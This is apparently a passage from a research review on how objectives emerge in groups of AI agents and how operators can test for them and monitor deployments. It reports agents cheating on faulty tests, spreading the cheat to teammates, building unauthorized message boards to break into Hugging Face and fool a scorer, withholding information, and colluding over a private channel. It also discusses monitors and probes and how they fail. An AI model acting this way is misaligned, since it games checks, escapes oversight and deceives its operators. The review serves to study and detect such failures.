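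Part of the gap came from refusals. When some members of a team refused, the other agents stopped emailing them and carried on. If each of five agents independently refuses half the time, and the team fails to deliver only when all five refuse, it fails about 3% of the time. But the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed all refusals. They attribute the rest to agents that lost sight of the ethical limits while working on narrow parts of the problem, and to agents that failed to correct one another. They had chosen the tasks to provoke such conflicts, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

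These teams were given their business goal, so they are not evidence of an emergent objective. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that no such study has shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a model's good behaviour when tested alone does not guarantee good behaviour in a group.

### How cheating spread in experiments

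The best controlled evidence for that claim is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, published in November 2026. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. The task was the one with a faulty test that agents could pass only by breaking the rules. Vaid could change one item in what an agent saw while keeping the model and the rule the same. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna and come from several experiments.

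| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| New problem, after an accepted cheat on the first | 70% |
| New problem, after an empty record on the first | 32% |
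| New problem, with only notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% |

The carry-over to new problems mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with written notes, so it seems to have depended on the conversation so far rather than on a lasting change in the agent. Other models differed a good deal. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

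Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents stayed honest. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents kept quiet, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. The spread depended heavily on the task, as none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

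These networks resemble the crowd of copiers more than a group with an objective. Nothing suggests that they would have restored the cheating if someone had removed it, but Vaid did not test this because the planted cheater was there throughout.

### Imitation, shared flaws, deference or selection

Vaid's experiments suggest that cheating spreads by imitation, because many of the groups differed only in the cheat that agents could see. Much of this imitation may be agents copying a method that works rather than deferring to the team. When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate. The label also mattered, so agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission too.

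Imitation cannot explain the first cheat. The tendency of identical copies to act alike might explain it, but in Vaid's experiments, having the same weights was not enough to make agents cheat often. With an empty record and no statement about what counted as accepted, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, although they had no cheat to copy.

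The Hugging Face incident began in a similar way. Agents running the same model met impossible tasks and came up with the same ideas separately. The founder of the main message board did not know that others had set up a different one hours earlier, and two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. The later growth looks more like imitation. After one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face, participation among those active on the board rose within hours from about 20% to over 90%. The speed alone does not prove that agents were following one another, because agents with the same problem might each have adopted a promising method regardless of what the others did.

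Deference may explain why agents gave up their own work for others'. OpenAI trains its models to delegate tasks to subagents through an official tool, and believes that they carried this habit over to improvised channels and that training then reinforced it. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A quarter of the agents in the motive analysis cited an assignment or division of labour, which is consistent with deference. But agents that expected to benefit from teamwork would also accept assignments, and nobody has compared the research model with a version that lacked subagent training.

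Anderson adds an explanation based on selection. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help, so groups will tend to form around ambitious goals. Within a group, the goals that make agents seek influence may spread furthest. If operators or accidents keep breaking groups up, the groups with the most persistent goals will remain.

The message board returned after OpenAI wiped the first one, but agents could have rebuilt it without any group or goal having survived. The main research model had been in training while earlier boards existed, and its agents then met the same kind of impossible task. The agents' aim also stayed modest, and Anderson calls the incident mixed evidence. The evidence for selection during training is stronger, since OpenAI found that its models had earned rewards for getting around restrictions, but that process selects habits in a single model. Showing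 selection among groups would require evidence that groups which had survived several clean-ups pursued more persistent goals than new groups of the same model.

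## Tests that tell a new objective from a new strategy

An agent's behaviour usually fits several objectives. A seller that cuts its price may want more profit, a bigger lead over its rivals or cheaper goods for its customers. If it later stops cutting, its objective may have changed, or it may have found a better way to pursue the same one. Watching it for longer in the same market may not show which, because both explanations can keep predicting the same actions. A tester has to find a situation in which they predict different actions.

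### An example with a depleted resource

The two payoff tables from the model by Weitz and colleagues provide such a situation. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rich state:** A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Rich state:** A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Depleted state:** A cooperates | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| **Depleted state:** A defects | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

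Suppose A plays a single round and wants either the highest payoff for itself or the biggest lead over its partner. When the resource is rich, defecting raises A's payoff (from 3 to 5 if the partner cooperates, from 0 to 1 if the partner defects) and its lead (from 0 to 5, or from −5 to 0), so A defects under either objective. When the resource is depleted, defecting lowers A's payoff (from 5 to 3, or from 1 to 0) but still raises its lead (from 0 to 2, or from −2 to 0). A now cooperates if it maximizes its own payoff and defects if it maximizes its lead. If it maximized the pair's total payoff, it would cooperate in both states.

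An agent that maximizes its own payoff and starts cooperating as the resource runs down has changed its action but not its objective. If A instead begins to care about its lead while the resource is rich, its objective changes but its actions don't, so an operator who tests it only in the rich state won't detect the change.

Psychologists call these three orientations individualistic, competitive and prosocial. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) used this scheme to classify the reasoning of language-model agents but left out the competitive category, on the grounds that its agents were maximizing their own payoffs directly. Its classification therefore could not have identified any competitive agents.

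Objectives can also differ by degree. Suppose A maximizes its own payoff plus w times its partner's. The weight w is 0 for a selfish agent, −1 for one that maximizes its lead and 1 for one that maximizes the total. If the partner cooperates, A loses 2 points by cooperating in the rich state and the partner gains 3, so A cooperates only if w is above 2/3. In the depleted state, A gains 2 points by cooperating and the partner gains 4, so A cooperates if w is above −1/2. An agent that defects in the rich state and cooperates in the depleted one could therefore have any weight between −1/2 and 2/3, which includes some spiteful agents and some fairly generous ones.

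Intermediate resource levels narrow the range of possible weights w. At level n, where the payoffs are a mixture of the two tables, A is indifferent if w = (4n − 2)/(4 − n). If A switches from cooperating to defecting at n = 0.5, its weight is 0; if it switches at n = 0.7, its weight is about 0.24. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* estimates a weight of this kind, θ, by assuming that each agent took the other's payoff function to be the same as its own. The estimate would be wrong if an agent believed something else about its rival.

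### A procedure

The same reasoning works for other suspected objectives:

1. List the objectives that fit what the agent has done, along with explanations that involve no new objective, such as a false belief, a habit or a plan for later rounds.
2. Find a condition in which at least two of these explanations predict different actions.
3. Create that condition by changing the payoffs, the partner or what the agent knows, and keep everything else the same.
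4. Discard the explanations that predicted the wrong action, and repeat with the rest.

If A defects in the depleted state, it may believe that the resource is still rich, so the tester can state the resource level and ask which action earns more points. If A is defecting out of habit, swapping the labels of the two actions should change what it does. To rule out retaliation and long-term plans, the tester can use a new partner and announce that there will be only one round. A might also want to hurt its partner rather than get ahead. To test this, the tester can offer A a choice: 3 points for itself and 2 for its partner, or nothing for either. An agent that maximizes its lead takes the points, while one that only wants its partner to do badly chooses nothing for either.

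In *neuralFOMO* (2025), an agent running Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score, which the paper treats as envy. But the agent had been cooperating until the opponent made an aggressive move, so it may have been retaliating. Offering the agent the same choice against an opponent that had always cooperated would distinguish envy from retaliation.

Agents also make mistakes. Suppose each kind of agent takes the wrong action for its objective 10% of the time. A defection in the depleted state is then nine times as likely to come from a lead-maximizer as from an own-payoff maximizer. If the tester initially gave the competitive objective a probability of 1 in 1,000, three defections in a row would raise it to 42%, and four to 87%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent. An agent that has misread the payoff table will defect every time, so the tester should also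 reword the prompt.

To show that an objective is new, the tester has to know what the agent did before. This is fairly easy if the agent's weights are fixed and the operator has saved its earlier context and notes. The tester can restore them in a copy of the agent, run the same test on both versions and compare the results.

### Why observation alone is not enough

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total score. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell posed in 2000, as the problem of inferring the reward function from an expert's behaviour. Engineers use it, for example, to learn from human drivers how a self-driving car should behave on unfamiliar roads.

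Inverse reinforcement learning can't single out one reward function by observing an agent in one fixed environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A constant reward fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Doubling all the rewards leaves the best action unchanged. Finally, two quite different rewards may favour the same behaviour, as A's payoff and A's lead do in the rich state.

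More data from the same environment would not help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups reward functions into classes whose members remain indistinguishable even with infinite data. It also notes that knowing the class is often enough. An operator who will only run A with a rich resource doesn't need to know whether A's objective is its payoff or its lead, because A will defect in either case.

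*Learning from Failures* (2025) applies the method to language models to recover the rewards used to train them. It narrows the set of possible rewards by focusing on the examples that an inferred reward gets wrong.

Changing the environment helps more. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that if two reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task, they differ only by a constant. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two environments can be enough if they differ suitably in how actions lead to outcomes or in how much future rewards count. This proof assumes that agents sometimes choose worse actions but choose better ones more often.

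These results also depend on assumptions that AI agents may violate. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual proofs require the agent to behave the same way whoever is collecting the data. An agent that recognizes a test could cooperate there and defect elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how behaviour also leaves the agent's beliefs about the world undetermined. Two agents with the same objective but different beliefs may act alike until conditions change.

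*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that with several agents, the observed behaviour may be only one of many equilibria. In the queue game with a 90% chance of another round, constant flooding and cooperation backed by Grim are both equilibria for agents that care only about their own payoff. A group can therefore move from one to the other without any agent acquiring a new objective.

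### Recognizing a strategy from its moves

An agent's strategy is easier to identify than its objective, especially with a well-chosen partner. If the partner cooperates, defects twice and then cooperates again, five common rules each produce a different sequence of moves.

| Rule | Moves against a partner playing CDDCC |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | CCCCC |
| Always defect | DDDDD |
| Tit for tat | CCDDC |
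| Grim | CCDDD |
| Win-stay lose-shift | CCDCC |

The classifier that Huynh and colleagues applied to language models used ordinary play, without such a partner. Its input was the joint outcome of each round, and its output was one of four rules, the five above without Grim. Simpler classifiers also did well on error-free games, but this one, a network that processes the moves in order, performed best when each move had a 5% chance of random error. At that rate, errors affect at least one of an agent's ten moves in 40% of games. The researchers kept only predictions with a probability above 0.9, and added labels for any other rules that also fitted a game.

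The classifier's accuracy of about 94% applies only to artificial players. Its accuracy on language models is unknown because nobody knows what rule a language model follows, if it follows one. The classifier must also choose one of its four labels, so it may label a Grim player as tit for tat or a constant defector, and discarding low-confidence labels may not remove this error.

The paper's results are inconsistent too. Its analysis lists win-stay lose-shift as Llama 3.1 405B's most common strategy, at 46.5%, but its conclusion describes the model as often defecting in every round. The main text associates Arabic and Vietnamese prompts with constant defection, but in the appendix constant defection is most common in English and unconditional cooperation is most common in Vietnamese.

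A classifier like this can help show that an agent's strategy changed between two periods, if both contain enough informative moves, but it can't show why. Tit for tat, for example, suits both an agent that wants a high payoff over many rounds and one that cares about fairness.

### Unwilling or unable?

An agent that fails to help may have a competitive objective, or it may just be bad at the task. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separated these explanations by automating half of an exchange. Ten copies of one model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most held by other agents. Agents lost nothing by sharing information, and the prompt instructed every agent to maximize the group's total revenue.

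In one condition, software requested every missing piece, so the agents only had to share what they had and submit finished tasks. In another, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the number a simple cooperative program completed.

| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
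| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was poor at requesting what it needed. The three OpenAI models did well when software shared information for them and badly when they had to share it themselves, so Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models were withholding it.

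That conclusion is convincing for o3 but not for o3-mini. Automatic requests should only have helped, yet they cut o3-mini's output by two thirds. Its agents also submitted just 61% of the tasks for which they had all the pieces, compared with 95% without automation, and submitting a task does not depend on willingness to share. The number of requests may have overwhelmed them. Explicit mentions of withholding or leverage appeared in 39.3% of o3's private thoughts and only 0.1% of o3-mini's.

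Even o3's withholding of information does not establish that it had a competitive objective. Sharing left the sender's revenue unchanged, so an agent that cared only about its own revenue would have been indifferent. An agent that wanted to stay ahead would have withheld information, but so would one that believed it could trade the information for something. One o3 agent called a piece "a great bargaining chip", which suggests it hoped to trade.

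The researchers then paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, and o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100, still less than half of the possible 204. A task paid $10,000, so a piece was worth about $2,500 to its recipient. An agent determined to stay ahead of that recipient would have refused the bonus. An agent that compared itself with the average of the other nine would have accepted, since a shared piece raised that average by only about $280. The result is therefore evidence against the first kind of rivalry but not the second. Without any bonus, instructions that spelled out when to request, send and submit raised o3's output by 83%, so its low output may have been partly due to misunderstanding the task.

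### Signatures of reciprocity

*SODE* (May 2026) measures how agents respond to different partners. It tested five small open models in 30-round games against generous opponents and extortionate ones, which cooperate just often enough to make cooperating with them worthwhile while taking most of the gain. Its main measure is

Δ = cooperation rate with generous opponents − cooperation rate with extortionate opponents

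A second measure, Δ, is the agent's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after the opponent exploited it. Qwen3-8B scored 0.53 and Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 0.02. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 28 percentage points more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, a pattern the paper calls passive compliance.

Low scores are hard to interpret. Agents that always cooperate or always defect have a Δ of 0, and a perfectly selfish agent may too, because cooperating can pay best even against an extortioner. Suppose the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting its partner and 0 after mutual defection. With the queue game's payoffs, an agent that always cooperates with it earns about 1.9 points a round, compared with 1 for constant defection. An agent that refuses to cooperate gives up points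 to punish the extortioner, so a high Δ may reflect a concern for fairness.

Qwen's Δ rose from 0.53 to 0.80 when it was reminded that maximizing each round's payoff might not maximize the total. The payoffs were unchanged, which suggests the agent had the same objective and adopted a better strategy. The paper's summary table makes the effect look larger than it was, because it puts Qwen's 0.80 next to the average of 0.29 for all three reasoning models.

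The most direct test of objectives used single rounds, so an agent could not expect anything back from its partner. Agents were told either that future opponents would see their choice or that it was anonymous. Reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when their choice was public, and the other models 3.9 points more often. An agent that cared only about its partner's payoff would have cooperated equally in both conditions, so the agents seem to have cooperated partly for the sake of their reputations. This inference holds only if they believed the promise of anonymity.

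### Messages, private reasoning and activations

An agent's words are not always a reliable shortcut to its objective. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) compared what agents told their partners, what they wrote in private and what was going on inside the model. Copies of Gemma 3 12B played the prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds with a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona. The experimenters flipped 10% of moves at random, so a defection could be an accident.

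The deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, while neutral agents broke 1.1% and benevolent agents broke none. Messages were therefore good evidence of intent only when they came from honest agents.

The researchers then tried to tell planned betrayals from accidents in rounds where a deceptive agent had promised to cooperate but defected. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random planned betrayal above a random accident. A classifier that used the text of the agent's private reasoning scored 0.50, no better than guessing, while one that used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text, scored 1.00.

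This result is narrower than it looks. Only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were accidents, and the text classifier counted words and word pairs, so a better method might have found clues it missed. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also read the activations while the agent was stating its action, so the probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) may just detect which action the agent is about to name. That action differs between betrayers and cooperators whatever their objectives are.

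Probes can also detect the instruction to collude instead of the decision to do so. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) trained probes on agents that had been told to collude, and found that the probes transferred only partly to collusion that emerged without instructions. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) added agents that received the same instruction but refused it. The published kind of probe failed to separate these agents from colluders (AUC 0.46). A probe trained to separate the two groups had an AUC of 1.00, but only 0.61 after the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the context.

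Probes worked better on agents that received identical prompts and could choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices scored 0.73 on colluders and refusers with the instruction removed, so the activations contain some information about the decision. In a further test, some agents had the collusive goal trained into their weights, and no prompt mentioned it. Probes identified these agents with an AUC of 0.995, although they may have detected other traces of that training. Reading the public discussion would often not have exposed the collusion, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the group's target before the vote.

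A probe for an objective that nobody planted has a further problem: it needs examples whose objectives are known. The payoff test could supply them. A tester could give many agents the same prompt, sort them by whether they defect in the depleted state, and compare their activations in the rich state. Own-payoff maximizers and lead-maximizers both defect in the rich state, so a probe that separated them there could not be relying on the action alone.

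### When the objective belongs to the group

A group may coordinate without any one member's record showing it. Suppose two bidding agents use a shared random number to decide which of them bids high in each auction. Each agent's bids look like coin flips, but in every auction exactly one of the two bids high. If each agent chose at random independently, their bids would match in about half the auctions, and 20 auctions without a match would occur about once in a million tries.

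Riedl applied a more general version of this comparison to the groups that guessed numbers. Let Vₜ be the group's total error in round t, and let Xₖ,ₜ describe agent k's guess. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where the sum runs over all agents. If S is positive, the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do when added together. To check that this was more than noise, Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data, in which he mixed up the agents' identities or shifted their guesses in time relative to one another.

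Across 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, the combined evidence was overwhelming, but only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% significance level. That is fewer than expected by chance, so the test is a poor way to examine a single deployment. A positive score is also weak evidence about objectives, since the groups without personas showed strong dependence over time but little coordinated movement towards the target.

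An emergent objective is an outcome that a group pursues although nobody assigned it. Finding one again requires an intervention. Suppose several sellers pay 10 per unit for a product and keep its price at 14, where they sell 100 units and together earn a profit of 400. The tester changes demand so that they could sell 300 units at 12 and earn 600. Sellers that keep prices high only for profit should now lower them. If the price stays at 14 even after the tester has explained the new demand to all the sellers and let them talk to each other, profit is no longer a good explanation for the high price.

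The tester can then look for what sustains the high price by replacing the sellers one at a time with fresh copies that have the same task and no memory of the others. If the price stays high after every seller has been replaced, no seller's private memory can explain it. Next, the tester can delete the shared records. If the high price disappears, the records were sustaining it, and if it returns, the model and the task are probably enough to recreate it.

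OpenAI unintentionally ran part of this test when it wiped the message board before the Hugging Face attack, but the agents that built new boards had impossible tasks of their own. A cleaner test would give the agents solvable tasks and access to an existing board. If they still joined the effort to fool the scorer, having an impossible task could not be the reason.

Tests of rivalry between groups need one more comparison, because an agent may harm another team only as a side effect of helping its own. To separate these motives, an experiment let people contribute to either of two pools. Both pools helped their own group, but one also harmed a rival group. People gave almost exclusively to the harmless pool. If agents on competing teams preferred the harmful pool when both required the same contribution, loyalty to their own team would not explain the choice.

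## Monitoring a deployment and acting on warnings

Testing an agent's objective takes time and usually requires a copy of the agent or control over its surroundings, so an operator can't test every agent in a live system. Monitoring takes less work and can run continuously. It can show that a group's behaviour has changed, and roughly when, so the operator knows where to look more closely.

### What to record

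If an agent starts flooding a shared queue, it may be retaliating, reacting to a loss of capacity, or following a new strategy. An operator needs several kinds of records to tell which.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Actions, in exact order | Did A flood first, or did B? |
| Messages and their recipients | Had the agents made an agreement? |
| Payoffs | Did flooding get A's jobs through? |
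| State of the shared resource | Had capacity already fallen? |
| Model version, instructions and notes | Did an update come just before the change? |
| Who interacted with whom | Was B a new partner? |

Timestamps alone may not show which agent flooded first, because two agents can act within the same second. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, studies an American futures market using an audit trail that includes a sequence number to order trades within each second and identifies the buyer and seller in every trade.

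Records of AI agents are usually incomplete. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found that few log formats cover all of the following: tool calls, memory, messages between agents and changes in the outside world. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) adds that a log of who interacted with whom does not show what each agent had permission to do. Without a record of permissions, an operator can't tell whether an agent that stopped a rival's program broke a rule.

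### Normal agents in an abnormal group

Suppose 20 agents each flood the queue in 10% of rounds. On average two flood at once, and if they decide independently, the variance of that number is 1.8. If every pair of agents has a correlation r between its choices, the variance is

N p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r),

where N is the number of agents and p is the probability that each one floods. At r = 0.2 the variance is 8.64, nearly five times as high, so the server faces many more rounds in which a large number of agents flood together. Each agent's own log still shows 10%. An operator should therefore track how much the number of defectors varies, as well as its average. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, makes the wider point that researchers can measure a group's behaviour even if its members remain black boxes.

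Agents also influence each other's decisions. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), 12 copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, acted as security monitors that either escalated an alert to a human or dismissed it. The prompt rewarded agents for matching their partners, and each agent remembered its last five interactions. Two of the alerts differed only in one minor record. Agents judging alone dismissed these two alerts at rates about 4 percentage points apart. In a group where agents could see one another's choices but not the reasons for them, the gap was 28 points in the opposite direction. Testing single agents would not have predicted the size of the gap or which alert the group dismissed more often.

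Logs of the group's normal operation were more useful. The researchers used them to estimate how likely an agent was to dismiss an alert after seeing anywhere from zero to five dismissals. They then forecast what would happen if k of the N agents always dismissed. If the other agents dismiss at rate m, each agent sees dismissals at the rate

((N − k)m + k)/N,

and the forecast is the value of m that reproduces itself when agents respond to that rate. The forecasts for two, four and five such agents were 59.9%, 65.4% and 68.0%. The measured rates were 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5%.

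### A cumulative-sum alarm

Change-point detection looks for the moment when a stream of data begins to follow a different pattern. A common method is the cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, which *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes as a way to detect a rise in a hospital's failure rate. It keeps a running score:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + Wₙ)

Here Wₙ is the logarithm of how much likelier the latest observation is at the new rate than at the old one. If the operator wants to detect a rise in defection from 10% to 40%, each defection adds ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.386 to the score, and each cooperation subtracts 0.405, because ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.405. The score never falls below zero. With a threshold of 5, a short run could look like this:

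| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | C | D | C | D | D | C | D | C | D |
| Score | 0 | 1.39 | 0.98 | 2.37 | 3.75 | 3.35 | 4.73 | 4.33 | 5.72 |

This alarm goes off in round 9, sooner than usual, because the agent defected in more than half the rounds. At a defection rate of 40%, the score rises by an average of 0.4 × 1.386 − 0.6 × 0.405 = 0.311 per round and takes roughly 16 rounds to reach 5. At the old rate of 10%, it tends to fall by 0.226 per round and keeps returning to zero.

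Four defections in a row also set off the alarm, even if they happen by chance. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the average time to a false alarm is at least e raised to the power of the threshold.

| Threshold | Average rounds to a false alarm, at least | Rounds to detect a rise to 40%, about |
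|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 148 | 16 |
| 7 | 1,097 | 22 |
| 9 | 8,103 | 29 |

Raising the threshold by one unit multiplies the guaranteed time before a false alarm by 2.7 and adds only about three rounds of delay. However, an operator with 100 agents and a separate alarm for each gets false alarms about 100 times as often. Restoring the 148-round guarantee for the whole fleet requires a threshold of 9.6, which increases the delay to about 31 rounds.

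The operator can also add all the agents' moves to one joint score. If ten agents all start defecting 40% of the time, the joint score reaches 5 in about two rounds. If only one of them changes, the other nine pull the score down faster than that agent raises it, so the joint alarm will probably miss the change. Using both kinds of alarm covers both cases. But if the ten agents are copies that tend to act alike, a single shared mistake can add 13.9 points to the joint score in one round.

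### What the alarm misses

Operators need to know both rates in advance to set up this alarm, but *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) points out that they generally don't. With the steps used here, the score tends to rise only if the true defection rate exceeds 23%, so a lasting rise from 10% to 20% would set off the alarm only by chance. An alarm designed for that smaller rise would need about 113 rounds to detect it at the same threshold.

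The calculation also assumes that each move is independent of earlier ones, but an agent that retaliates is responding to earlier moves. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests monitoring how the data depend on the past instead. For the queue, this could mean counting only the rounds that follow a partner's cooperation, so that justified retaliation does not raise the score.

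A regular cycle may not set off the alarm. Suppose an agent that used to defect at random in 10% of rounds now defects in three consecutive rounds out of every 30. Its average defection rate is unchanged, and the alarm never goes off because the score reaches only 4.16 in each cycle and returns to zero 11 rounds later. Autocorrelation at a lag of 30 rounds would reveal the pattern. An agent that alternates between cooperation and defection does set off the alarm, in round 10 if it starts by cooperating. The score alone can't distinguish this alternation from a breakdown, but period-two adherence can.

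Normal behaviour may change too. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that learned the answers to 50 questions from one another, with the answers to ten of the questions changing over time. A monitor with fixed limits, set during an early calibration period, repeatedly flagged this legitimate learning. A monitor that kept updating its limits avoided most of these false alarms but could miss a gradual harmful change. Helm and colleagues conjecture that this trade-off applies to every monitor. An operator could run both kinds and investigate when only the fixed one raises an alarm.

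Alarms may also need recalibration after a model update. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a cumulative-sum alarm on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. It detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations on one model and 1 of 18 on the other. An alarm based on a different measure detected 11 and 16, respectively, but also went off in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift.

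### Observing and repairing cooperation

An alarm that monitors agents' actions shows that something changed but not why. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links agents' plans and messages to what then happens in their environment. At every step, the system logs each agent's plan, whether the agent is reasoning, waiting, acting or handling an interruption, and the state of every task before and after the agents act. Each task has conditions that software can check, such as having enough agents in the right place, at the same time, with the right tools. When an attempt fails, the log shows which condition the agents did not meet.

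In the main tests, teams played a game in which they collected resources worth from 1 point for wood to 80 for a diamond. Collecting a diamond takes three agents with iron pickaxes. The agents either worked without communicating, followed a leader or spoke in a fixed order. The table gives average scores over five runs.

| Team | No communication | Leader | Fixed speaking order |
|---|---|---|---|
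| 3 GPT-5.4 agents | 809 | 267 | 182 |
| 6 GPT-5.4 agents | 691 | 230 | 35 |
| 3 GPT-5.4-mini agents | 147 | 39 | 29 |
| 6 GPT-5.4-mini agents | 87 | 142 | 27 |

Communication usually lowered the score, partly because it used up limited time. Three GPT-5.4 agents completed about 100 steps when they didn't communicate, 68 when they had a leader, and 54 when they took turns speaking. Scores varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

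The log also shows why an operator should judge cooperation by its results as well as the process. When the three GPT-5.4 agents worked without communicating, their attempts fell short of the tool requirements by 24% on average. The shortfall was 11% with a leader and 7% when they spoke in order. By this measure they coordinated better when they communicated, but they achieved much less than they did without communication.

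COOP² can also intervene. Before the agents act, it predicts whether their plans will meet the conditions of their current task. If it predicts that they won't, it opens a temporary channel for the agents involved and tells them which condition they are likely to miss. In one run, three GPT-5.4-mini agents kept collecting wood after they had enough to move on. After one of these interventions, they began making tools, and they later reached stone and coal. The paper's abstract reports improvements in two environments, but the results consist of this one run, with no matching runs for comparison.

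These agents shared one score, so they failed by miscoordinating rather than by defecting. Among rivals, an extra channel could help agents settle a dispute, but it could also help them collude, as the private channel did for Anthropic's pricing agents.

### Automatic pauses

Some failures develop too fast for a person to step in. On May 6, 2010, a large investor used an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Other automated traders bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, which raised the volume. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts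 in about 15 seconds, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200. A program that sells 9% of volume would respond to those trades alone by selling about 2,400 more contracts.

By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds, during which traders could still submit, change or cancel orders. The market reopened with an auction, prices stabilized and the E-mini soon began to recover, even though the selling program ran until 2:51. The pause gave buyers time to return without removing the program that had caused the trouble.

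The pause covered only that market. Many individual shares and funds kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders' holdings responded to price changes the same way during the crash as on the three days before. A monitor looking for a change in that relationship would have detected nothing unusual during the crash.

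If agents share several servers, pausing one may likewise push the overload onto the others. When the pause ends, the agents may all retry at once. The exchange's auction avoided such a rush by collecting orders before any took effect, and a server could admit waiting jobs in random order. The operator also has to decide whether agents may talk during a pause, since they could agree on a truce or on prices.

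### Rate limits, staged updates and rollback

A rate limit acts earlier than a pause and reduces what an agent gains by defecting. In the earlier example of ten agents, one that sends 30 requests a second while the others send one gets 77% of the server's capacity. If the server accepts at most two requests a second from each agent, the flooding agent gets only 18%. The limit also reduces the damage if all ten flood, because the server then handles 20 requests a second instead of 300. The limit works only if an agent can't open extra accounts.

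An operator can reduce the risk of a new model changing every agent at once by updating a few agents first and comparing them with the rest. Updating whole groups is safer than updating one member of each, because mixing models can itself cause failure, as it did when a Qwen agent joined Gemini agents in the collective-risk game. If a mixed group does badly, the operator also can't tell whether the new model is worse or merely incompatible with the old one.

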